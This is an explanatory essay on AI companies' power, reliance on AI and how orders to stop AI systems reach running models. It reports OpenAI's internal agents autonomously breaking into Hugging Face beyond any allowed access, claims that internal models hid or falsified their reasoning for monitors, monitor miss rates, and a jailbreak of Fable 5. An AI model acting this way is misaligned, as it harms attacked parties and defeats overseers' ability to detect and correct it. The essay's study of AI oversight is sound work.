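In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to about 50 partners, including Google and Amazon, to repair important software before attackers had similar tools. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations. The company estimated that a major attack on most partners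 could affect over 100 million people.

A private company was thus deciding who could prepare for a new kind of attack, which would normally be a job for a government's security agencies. Transformer, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the White House soon asked Anthropic not to widen access further. Officials worried that the model might reach the wrong people and that Anthropic lacked the compute to supply both more customers and the government. The White House had no specific legal power to block the expansion. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime."

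The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricting access to models like Mythos concentrates control in a few companies and US agencies, and distracts them from strengthening defenses. The article cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that openly available models are only six to nine months behind the frontier, so everyone would soon have a comparable model anyway. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months. It wanted to use that time to fix software, and said nobody had yet developed safeguards good enough for a general release.

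These two criticisms are in tension. If everyone can use a similar model within nine months, one restricted release gives its owner only a temporary advantage. The advantage would last if companies withheld each new model, so that the public was always some months behind. A six-month delay is tolerable when models improve slowly, but it could leave a few people with overwhelming capabilities if AI were rapidly improving itself.

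Mythos did create a mild form of exclusive access for a while. About 200 organizations had access, and many were competitors, so they were unlikely to conspire. On June 9, Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, which passed risky requests to an older model. Three days later, a government order led Anthropic to withdraw both Mythos and Fable 5. The break-in at Hugging Face in July showed that OpenAI also had comparable AI, but mainly in an internal model that the public couldn't use.

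### The East India Company

A private company has ruled a large territory before. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) points to the British East India Company, which by the nineteenth century had its own army and government and collected taxes. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia, and later charters allowed it to raise troops, build forts and make war on non-Christian rulers.

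In 1764 the East India Company's forces defeated the Mughal emperor and his allies. The next year the emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighboring provinces. Those taxes helped pay for more soldiers, who conquered more land to tax, somewhat as AI companies can use compute to earn revenue and then spend that revenue on more compute. By the early 1800s, the Company had around 200,000 soldiers, about twice as many as the British army, by the historian William Dalrymple's count.

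Parliament took almost a century to bring the Company under control, even though many of its shareholders lived in Britain. Parliament got its chance in 1772, when the Company, close to bankruptcy after a famine in Bengal, asked the government for a loan. Parliament granted the loan in 1773 and imposed some supervision in return. In 1784 it set up a board, which included ministers, to oversee the Company's political and military affairs. Laws passed in 1813 and 1833 ended the Company's trading monopolies. The Crown took over its territory and army only in 1858, after many of its Indian soldiers had rebelled.

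The comparison with an AI company fails in several ways. The Company's charter gave it explicit legal powers, and Parliament could change the terms each time the charter came up for renewal. AI companies have no comparable charter. The Company also ruled people thousands of miles from London, whereas an AI company that defied its own government would have its offices and many of its machines within reach of the police.

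But the Company needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers, and their rebellion finally ended its power. An AI company with robot soldiers would not face that danger. The outcome in India is also a warning that correction may not give people a say in who governs them. Parliament overruled the Company, but Indians still had no vote.

### Starlink's coverage in Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack disrupted a satellite internet service that the Ukrainian military used. A Ukrainian minister publicly asked Elon Musk for help, and within hours Musk's company SpaceX switched on its own satellite service, Starlink. Ukrainian troops soon relied on Starlink to communicate and to guide drones, which gave the owner of a private company a say in where an army could operate.

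Later that year, Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to occupied Crimea for a naval drone attack on the Russian fleet. Musk refused, and said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk said he had switched off existing coverage, but Isaacson later corrected this because Crimea had not had coverage.

Reuters reported in 2025, citing sources, that Musk ordered staff to cut Starlink coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in September 2022, and that Ukrainian troops lost contact with one another. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Employees can check a leader's power only if some of them refuse orders, and if Reuters is right, Musk's staff carried this one out, so he didn't need AI to get around them.

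Starlink shows that a company can make a decision that usually belongs to a government, but Musk had much less power than a state. He could deny Ukraine a service, but he couldn't tax Ukrainians or command their troops, and SpaceX remained subject to US law. Ukraine was also a foreign customer at war, with no comparable network available. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, which made coverage partly a matter for the US government. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine off if it didn't agree to a deal over its minerals. Musk denied this. If the report is true, the US government was using its influence over the network to pressure an ally.

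### Companies that govern some part of life

A company can take over some of a state's functions without an army. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale introduced the idea of functional sovereignty in the LPE Project's *From Territorial to Functional Sovereignty*. A platform can rule over one activity wherever it happens, much as a state rules over a territory. Amazon, for example, sets the terms on which other businesses sell through its site and settles disputes between buyers and sellers. Many customers prefer this to going to court, because Amazon is quicker and has a reason to keep regular customers happy.

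The more people rely on Amazon's judgment, the weaker their position if they disagree with it. Cities were in a similarly weak position when Amazon was choosing a site for its second headquarters. Chicago offered to let the company keep $1.32 billion of its workers' income taxes, and Stonecrest, Georgia, offered to give up 345 acres for a new city called Amazon. Pasquale has warned that large platforms will become "the de facto sovereigns of the 21st century" if they are left unchecked.

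That goes too far by the definition of de facto sovereignty used here. A court can overturn Amazon's ruling on a refund, and a legislature can change the rules of the company's marketplace. Functional sovereignty is closer to authority that a state lets someone else exercise and could take back, and the danger grows as taking it back becomes harder.

Singh and Reuel add that companies and states don't always compete for power. They distinguish four kinds of relationship and give a case of each.

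- A company's actions can weaken a state. Companies can resist regulation, threaten to move abroad or keep their models secret from inspectors. Singh and Reuel's case is Russia's use of Meta's platforms to interfere in the 2016 US election.
- A state can weaken a company, as the European Union does with rules that allow fines of up to 6% of annual turnover.
- A company can strengthen a state. China has built the developer DeepSeek's models into government services and surveillance, and the models follow its censorship rules.
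- A state can strengthen a company. In 2025, the Trump administration removed regulations on AI and backed Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure.

The Meta case is a poor example of corporate power because it was Russia that exercised the power. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that it is hard to tell when a company intends to weaken a state. They also point out that a company's help may strengthen a government at first but later leave it dependent on the company. The relationship could therefore change from support to dependence without anyone deciding that it should.

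### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar thinks gradual changes could be as dangerous as a coup. Ordinary people have leverage because they can withhold their labor, which nobody can confiscate. If AI did all the valuable work, they would lose that leverage even if nobody intended it. Companies and governments with the best AI would make better plans and better deals than everyone else. People might also find it harder to notice what was happening, because they would rely on AI systems to sort through a flood of information.

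In one future Hadshar describes, the United States still holds elections, but the parties use biased AI systems from large technology companies to choose their candidates. Hardly anyone has a job, and voters elect whoever promises the most generous payments. Voters are rich enough to be content, but a few powerful, unelected people control foreign policy and investment.

Hadshar accepts that almost everyone would lose influence, including many of today's elites, and that a large majority would therefore have reason to stop this concentration of power. But she doubts that they would coordinate in time, because a gradual process offers no clear moment to resist, as a military coup would. Her scenario depends heavily on AI replacing nearly all human work. If AI stopped improving at its level of December 2025, when she gave the interview, she would expect only a moderate concentration of power,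 like those that have happened before. She is also somewhat more worried about ambitious people using these changes than about the changes alone.

### Whether states would still have the final say

For now, states are more powerful than AI companies, which depend on them for courts, police and armies. Even a company's ownership of its chips is a legal right that a court has to enforce. Singh and Reuel note that governments can cut electricity, restrict access to chips or break up monopolies. They also cite the scholar Susana Coroado, who doubts that technology companies will replace states but thinks some may become wealthy enough to capture or ignore political institutions. The White House influenced Anthropic's plans for Mythos with little more than a request, although the company could have ignored it.

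However, these powers can be slow to use. Antitrust cases often take years, and US law allows monopolies gained without anticompetitive behavior. Davidson and colleagues add that a company can hide its size behind subsidiaries, and that blocking political action is often easier than starting it. Governments may also hesitate to use their powers. Nesta's *Law Professor Frank Pasquale Q&A* describes policymakers who avoid acting against technology companies for fear of harming innovation.

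A more serious reply is that the government itself may seize power. Davidson thinks AI would make it easier for elected leaders to remove the limits on their own authority, as happened in Venezuela. A president could replace reluctant officials with obedient AI systems and use cheap AI labor to monitor opponents or prosecute them selectively. The police and army would then offer no protection, because they answer to the president. A company that obeyed every government order would make such a seizure of power easier.

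In 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly preparing guidance that would let federal agencies use Anthropic's Mythos model, even though it had labeled the company a risk to the government's supply chain. The Stimson Center notes that the government took a tougher approach after a public clash over the military's use of Claude, and that officials could use safety measures to punish companies that don't comply. This doesn't prove that they did, and there were genuine security concerns about the model.

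Measures against a corporate coup can make it easier for a government to seize power, and vice versa. Hadshar points out that closer government oversight makes it harder for a company to stage a coup, but gives officials more control over the company's AI. Audits for secret loyalties involve a similar trade-off. A well-intentioned company might secretly build in a way to disable its systems if a government used them to seize power, and an audit could lead to the removal of that safeguard. But the safeguard would also give the company the kind of hidden control over a government's AI that makes a corporate coup possible.

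## How reliance on AI raises the cost of switching it off

A government can have the legal power and the technical means to stop an AI system and still leave it running because too many people depend on it. Suppose a hospital's AI system for reading scans starts making strange mistakes. If radiologists can take over the same afternoon, managers can switch it off on a hunch. But if most of the radiologists have left, switching it off would make patients wait weeks for a diagnosis, so managers will want much better evidence before they act.

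### A rule for when to stop

The hospital's choice comes down to a comparison. It should stop the system if the probability of harm (p) times the size of the harm (H) exceeds the cost of stopping (C):

p × H > C

The lowest suspicion that justifies a stop is therefore C/H, the cost of stopping divided by the harm. If the harm would be 1,000 and the cost of stopping is 10, in the same units, a 1% suspicion is enough. If reliance raises the cost of stopping to 200, the threshold rises to 20%, even though the system is no safer than before. The table gives other illustrative cases.

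| Situation | Cost of stopping | Suspicion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Few people rely on the system | 10 | 1% |
| Many rely on it and have no fallback | 200 | 20% |
| Many rely on it, but an older system can handle urgent work | 60 | 6% |
| The older system still works and staff still practice the skills | 25 | 2.5% |
| Essential services can't run without it | 1,000 or more | No suspicion is enough |

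In the last case, even harm that was certain wouldn't justify switching the system off. Whoever ran such a system would have the final say over it in practice, even if the off switch worked perfectly.

An authority may be able to restrict a system instead of stopping it. Suppose cutting off the system's internet access costs 40 units and prevents 600 of the 1,000 units of harm it could do. That is worthwhile once the suspected probability of harm exceeds 40/600, or about 7%. A full stop would prevent the other 400 units for an extra 160, so it is worthwhile only above 160/400, or 40%. An authority that can restrict the system can therefore act much earlier, but has reason to wait longer before a full stop.

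Reliance can increase the harm from a faulty system as well as the cost of stopping it. If stopping was justified at a 1% chance that the system was faulty, and both the harm and the cost rose twentyfold, it would still be justified at 1%. But the cost of stopping is immediate and nearly certain, while officials can only guess at the harm, and they may be blamed for the disruption even if they prevented something worse. A provider may want even more certainty before stopping the system. If stopping would lose it 50 in revenue, and it would have to pay for only a tenth of 1,000 in harm, it would wait until it was 50% sure the system was faulty.

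Waiting for better evidence also lets the cost of stopping grow. If that cost started at 10 and doubled every year, the threshold would reach 32% after five years. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 model under a government order three days after releasing it, when hardly anyone had had time to build a service around it. The same order would probably have cost customers far more a year later.

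### Staff, data and software

The most basic fallback when an AI system is switched off is people who can do its work, and most companies still have them. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports a US Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26 in which 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, 2.3% said it had increased it and 2.0% said it had reduced it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, who expected AI to cut jobs at their firms by an average of 0.7% over the next three years.

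Even if an organization keeps its staff, their skills can fade once they rely on AI. A study reported in 2025 compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors at four Polish endoscopy centers began using AI to spot precancerous growths. The doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients may explain some of the drop. Still, a hospital that planned to fall back on these doctors might overestimate how well they would manage without the AI.

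Switching to a different AI provider is often slow. Claudia Wee explains in *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* (Internet Policy Review, 2026) that to switch, a customer may need its data, encryption keys, software licenses, trained staff and enough computing capacity elsewhere. Even with all its data, the customer may not be able to reproduce what the old model did with it. A hospital would then have to test the replacement before using it on patients.

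In 2025, Britain's competition authority found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched providers in a year. Some who stayed were no doubt satisfied, but the authority also blamed technical barriers and the fees providers charged for moving data out. European law now requires cloud providers to help customers leave, but it can't make different companies' AI models behave the same way.

Finance and health care have a lot to lose if their AI systems are suddenly switched off. Wee cites a British survey in which 86% of financial firms reported using AI, including for fraud detection. About half of the hospital trusts in England's National Health Service have AI tools that help radiologists review chest X-rays. These figures don't measure how much harm a shutdown would do. A bank could go months without an AI system that writes advertisements, but a day without fraud monitoring might be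 expensive. The radiologists still review the X-rays themselves, so losing the tools would probably slow them down but not stop diagnosis.

With money and time, customers can leave even a failing provider safely. In October 2022, a British court ordered the liquidation of UKCloud, which served many public bodies. The government supplied £20 million in working capital to keep the company's services running, and by February 2023 all the customers had moved, reportedly without unexpected disruption to public services. An authority that needed to stop an AI system within an hour would not have four months to move the system's users.

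### What two outages cost

A 2024 outage shows what can happen when a supplier that many organizations share fails without warning. On July 19, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at $500 million.

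The insurer Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies lost $5.4 billion, not counting Microsoft. Health care lost $1.94 billion and banking $1.15 billion. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later examined the online services of 2,232 US hospitals and found disruptions at 759. About a fifth of the affected services were ones staff use directly in patient care, such as health records.

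On October 20, 2025, two automated programs at Amazon's cloud business conflicted and erased the internet address of a database service in Northern Virginia. Engineers restored the database in about three hours, but other services that relied on it took until the afternoon to recover, about 15 hours after the trouble began. The website Downdetector received more than 17 million reports of problems with services such as Snapchat, Signal and several British banks. The risk analysis company CyberCube estimated insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million. Even the top of that range is far below the estimate for the CrowdStrike outage, probably because most customers could wait for Amazon to fix the problem.

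A planned shutdown with a week's notice would have cost much less than either of these outages, neither of which was a decision to stop an AI system. But an emergency shutdown may come with as little notice as they did. If stopping an AI system cost as much as the CrowdStrike failure cost the Fortune 500, a 1% chance of harm would justify stopping it only if the possible harm exceeded $540 billion. The CrowdStrike case also suggests that pausing a system for an hour to inspect it could cause days of disruption. Losing a product can be expensive even when it runs on a tiny share of machines.

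### Gradual disempowerment

Reliance on AI can grow without anyone planning it, because each company or ministry can have good reasons to adopt the next useful system. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over whole societies this way, even if no AI system seizes power. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues consider this dependence more important than voting and buying, and easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

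Consumers account for about 70% of US spending, and for over a century about 60% of national income has gone to labor. People can reliably buy coffee because they have money, and they have money mainly because their work is useful to someone. If AI did that work, wages would disappear, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments built schools and extended the vote in large part because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Culture has a cruder safeguard, since ideas that ruined the communities holding them have tended to die out with those communities. But AI systems could keep spreading such an idea however much it harmed people.

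Competition increases reliance on AI, because a company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to a faster one that lets AI decide. People also stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, so the skills may disappear before AI can fully do those jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues think that governments could move the problem elsewhere by protecting people from the economic effects. If a state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for money, which would give it more power over them. They would also lose their main hold over the state, because it would no longer depend on them for taxes.

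The stopping rule is little help against this kind of drift, because each AI system might follow its instructions and give no grounds for suspicion even as switching any of them off became more disruptive. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want researchers to track society as a whole, for example by measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

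*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technology advances without interruption while people gradually lose power. Societies suffer recessions, scandals and outages, any of which might lead voters or companies to pull back from AI. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that companies grown rich on AI could use their money to influence politics and public opinion.

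Governments already look after many people whose labor they don't need. Rich countries, for example, spend heavily on pensioners, who vote in large numbers. This suggests that voting can protect people who no longer work, at least while others do. Kulveit and colleagues expect that protection to weaken once governments no longer need the population's work, taxes or military service. No country has been in that position, so their prediction can't be checked against history.

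### The intelligence curse

Some governments already depend less on their people because most of their revenue comes from oil or minerals. Economists call the tendency of such governments to neglect their people the "resource curse". Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that revenue from AI could have the same effect on any state once AI can do nearly all the work.

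One way to track reliance on AI is to watch where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil brings in about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, while mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If AI companies paid a tenth of all corporate taxes in the average OECD country, a month without AI would put about 0.1% of the year's revenue at risk. If a state depended on AI as much as Saudi Arabia does on oil, a month without it would cost about 6% of the year's revenue, and the finance ministry would have a strong reason to oppose any shutdown.

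Norway is the obvious counterexample. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each resident, and its people are among the healthiest and best educated in the world. Drago and Laine reply that Norway was a stable democracy with honest, capable officials long before it found oil, and that few countries can copy this. They cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but strong democracies did not. This finding is more reassuring than Drago and Laine allow, because many of the countries adopting AI fastest are already democracies.

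Another objection draws on Eibl and Hertog's finding that credible threats of revolt led several Gulf monarchies, especially Oman, to build generous welfare states. Drago and Laine answer that such rulers could return to repression at any time, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones would make revolts much easier to prevent. Oil states also know that their oil, unlike AI, will run out, which gives them a reason to develop other industries and the workers for them.

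Another common reply is that people will always want humans in some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine accept this but doubt that those jobs would be funded, because a state that didn't need educated workers would have less reason to pay for schools. Their argument is weaker on who would buy what AI companies produce. Oil states can sell to foreigners, but AI companies need customers with incomes, and most people's incomes would be falling. Drago and Laine suggest that companies, governments and the very rich could trade mostly with one another. Such an economy is possible, but it would be much more extreme than any oil state's.

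*The Intelligence Curse* treats this outcome as avoidable and proposes remedies, including AI that helps people do their jobs instead of replacing them. Such tools would also keep skilled workers available if someone had to switch the AI off.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people will have far more time and choice than these accounts suggest. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its largest economic effects to take decades. Before that, companies have to turn new models into products, people have to learn to use them, and organizations have to change how they work. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organizations, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

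In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that access to a tool is weak evidence of how people use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Most American doctors used AI, but often to transcribe their notes. Only 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor think malpractice lawsuits, professional codes and regulation will keep doctors from carelessly handing over their decisions to AI.

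In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Surveys from 2026 partly test that claim. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026) collects the Census Bureau's figures on AI use by American businesses, and Willison (2026) breaks them down by business size in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) uses a more detailed supplement to the same survey.

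| Who uses AI | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All US businesses with employees (Kent Applied) | Early November 2025 | 17.3% |
| The same group (Kent Applied) | Early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| US health care and social assistance businesses (Kent Applied) | Early October 2026 | 27.6% |
| US businesses with at least 250 employees (Willison) | Average of six surveys to early October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Very large US finance, information and professional services firms (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*) | November 2025 to January 2026 | 50–60% |
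| Firms in four countries, according to their executives (Yotzov and colleagues) | Published February 2026 | 69% |

The surveys are hard to compare. The Census Bureau asks whether a business has used AI in the previous two weeks, and most American businesses are small. After early October it also replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence", to comply with an executive order. The first two surveys with the new wording gave 24.2% and 25.0%, so the change seems to have had little effect.

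American businesses have adopted AI faster than "decades" might suggest. The share using it rose by about 7 percentage points in 11 months, and at that pace half would be using it by around the end of 2029. Adoption also seems to have been faster than businesses expected. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% of businesses surveyed up to early May expected to be using AI within six months.

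But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about how deeply organizations rely on AI, and the evidence mostly supports them. Among American firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Most businesses could probably still turn it off without much trouble.

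These averages may be a poor guide to the few places where switching AI off would do the most harm. CrowdStrike's update reached less than 1% of Windows computers, yet it grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Large firms, which serve the most people, also use AI more than small ones.

Institutions that are slow to adopt a technology can also be slow to give it up. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment, despite the obvious drawbacks. They use the example to show how slowly new technology spreads, but it also suggests that an organization that takes ten years to adopt an AI system might need another ten to replace it.

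The deeper disagreement is about how much choice organizations have. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of change still depends mainly on people and organizations, even if AI keeps improving quickly. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, organizations that move cautiously will lose out to their competitors. Better evidence would come from industries where some companies keep people in charge of important decisions and others don't. If the cautious companies did just as well over several years, the gradual disempowerment argument would be much weaker.

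Narayanan and Kapoor think some dangers remain even when adoption is slow. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they note that an attacker doesn't have to wait for a hospital to reorganize. They want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They are mainly concerned with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but a hospital that can survive a cyberattack on its AI system can also survive an order to switch that system off.

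### Could an AI provider become too important to fail?

Governments rescue some banks because their collapse would hurt too many other people, and may hesitate to punish them for the same reason. In 2013, the US attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges might damage the national or even the world economy. He later insisted that no bank was too big to prosecute, but a regulator could face the difficulty he first described with an AI company whose customers couldn't do without it.

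In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might guarantee loans for AI infrastructure. She soon said that OpenAI was not asking for this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad business decisions. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that the United States had at least five major developers of frontier models and that "if one fails, others will take its place".

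Sacks's argument is fairly strong for developers that rent their machines. If OpenAI closed, the chips it uses would still be in data centers belonging to Microsoft, Oracle and others, who could rent them to its rivals. Customers would still have to adapt their software to another model, but they wouldn't have to wait for new data centers. The argument is weaker for a big cloud provider, because shutting down its data centers would also take the machines offline, and possibly several developers' models with them. It also fails if all the leading models share the fault that worries the regulator.

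Money is another reason to keep a failing company in business. Anthropic alone has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, so its collapse would also hurt its suppliers and their lenders. Some of the industry's debt is hard to see. In a Louisiana data center project that Wee describes, a separate company borrowed $27.3 billion, due by 2049, and Meta agreed to lease the buildings. If the leases end early and the property loses too much value, Meta will compensate the investors up to a limit. The published terms don't cover whether a hospital or bank that relied on the data center could keep its service.

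A company can go bankrupt without its services stopping. The American data center operator Cyxtera entered bankruptcy in June 2023, borrowed up to $200 million from existing lenders and reported that it continued to operate without interruption. A government can therefore let shareholders lose their money without cutting off customers, which weakens the case for a bailout. But bankruptcy doesn't solve the problem of a dangerous AI system, because the new owners would run the same system for the same dependent customers.

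Wee calls it a "continuity-funding gap" when a service needs more money to carry on, move elsewhere or shut down safely than anyone can provide in time. How a government fills that gap affects whether anyone can later correct the system. Paying only to keep the old system running leaves customers as dependent as before, whereas paying to move them to a replacement, as Britain did with UKCloud, makes it possible to switch the old system off.

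## How a stop order reaches a running AI system, and where it can fail

An order to stop an AI system has to pass through a chain of people, companies and machines, and the system keeps running if any necessary link fails. If an order depends on seven links that each work 95% of the time and fail independently, it succeeds only about 70% of the time (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70).

| Link | Who could delay or refuse |
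|---|---|
| Someone finds evidence of a problem | A developer that keeps the model or its records private, or an AI system that hides what it is doing |
| An authority issues a valid order | Officials who disagree about the evidence, or a court that suspends the order |
| The developer carries it out | Executives who contest the order, or staff who misjudge an alert |
| The cloud provider cuts off the machines | A provider that doubts the order binds it or doesn't want to lose the revenue |
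| The control plane stops the programs | Whoever controls the logins, or software that restarts stopped programs |
| The machines go off | The building's owner, or the government of the country where it stands |
| Someone confirms that the system stays off | A developer or provider that holds the only records |

An authority can sometimes skip a step, for example by going straight to the cloud provider when a developer refuses to stop a system. But it has to know the system exists before it can order anyone to stop it.

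### Finding out what is running

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI contacted the company about the attack. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face logins that had turned up in an investigation of its own systems. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them. According to Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realized only then that its own agents were the attackers. A regulator who wanted to stop the attackers on July 16 would not have known which company to send the order to.

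Officials could face the same difficulty in a larger crisis. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants found they needed to establish who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response.

OpenAI has since changed how it handles warnings. An AI monitor reads each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and alerts staff if the agent seems to be acting dangerously. Staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). CyberScoop reports that an unresolved alert will pause the work automatically. The change is sensible because in June OpenAI's staff traced an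 alert to the test and let the test continue. OpenAI believes the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

But a monitor can miss things. Anthropic tested the one it used with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitor caught 8 of the attacks in every trial, 12 in some trials and 20 in none, so running it again would not have helped with half of them. The attacks were designed for the test, so these figures don't measure how often the monitor would miss a real problem.

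Reading a model's reasoning also works only while the model shows its actual reasoning. People who spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* said that some of the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning entirely or written a misleading version for the monitors. If they are right, OpenAI's new alarm may be least reliable on the models where it is most needed.

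### Models that stay inside the company

More than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills in November 2026 that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be safely released. Some employees want to keep future frontier models for internal use, while others want to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous and the article gives no test results, so it is better evidence of what employees think than of how dangerous the models are. However, there is public evidence of the models' abilities: an unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

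Keeping a model internal prevents outsiders from misusing it, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that this "doesn't make it safe." Fewer people can notice an internal model's faults, and it may have more access to the company's own systems than a customer's copy would. An internal model carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in. CyberScoop reports that in later tests, OpenAI found that non-public models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Internal models may therefore be more dangerous partly because they run without the public version's protections. OpenAI now plans to apply its safety benchmarks to models it doesn't release.

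Governments can't reliably tell which models a company uses internally, what the models can do or whether the company follows its own safety rules, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). Most legal duties begin when a company releases a model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes internally deployed systems as the ones the research community understands least.

Outsiders have often learned what they do know by luck or with the company's permission. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report that mentioned an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release it. The public heard about OpenAI's internal research model because it had attacked someone, and about the debates in November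 because employees talked to a reporter. A regulator can't count on any of these happening in time.

### The order that switched off Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They shared an underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and only selected partners could use it. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a license to export either model or transfer it to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees.

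The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, reported that by several accounts the order was the first export control aimed at particular AI models.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side of the dispute. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that could turn the model into a working cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and used export controls only after the company refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, told Congress in July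 that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that other agencies had not reviewed it because no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that recalling models for such flaws would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law that set out a fair and transparent process.

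The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, who had used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same flaws and that every model tested could reproduce the exploit, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. If the results are right, other models still had the ability that worried the government after the order removed Fable 5.

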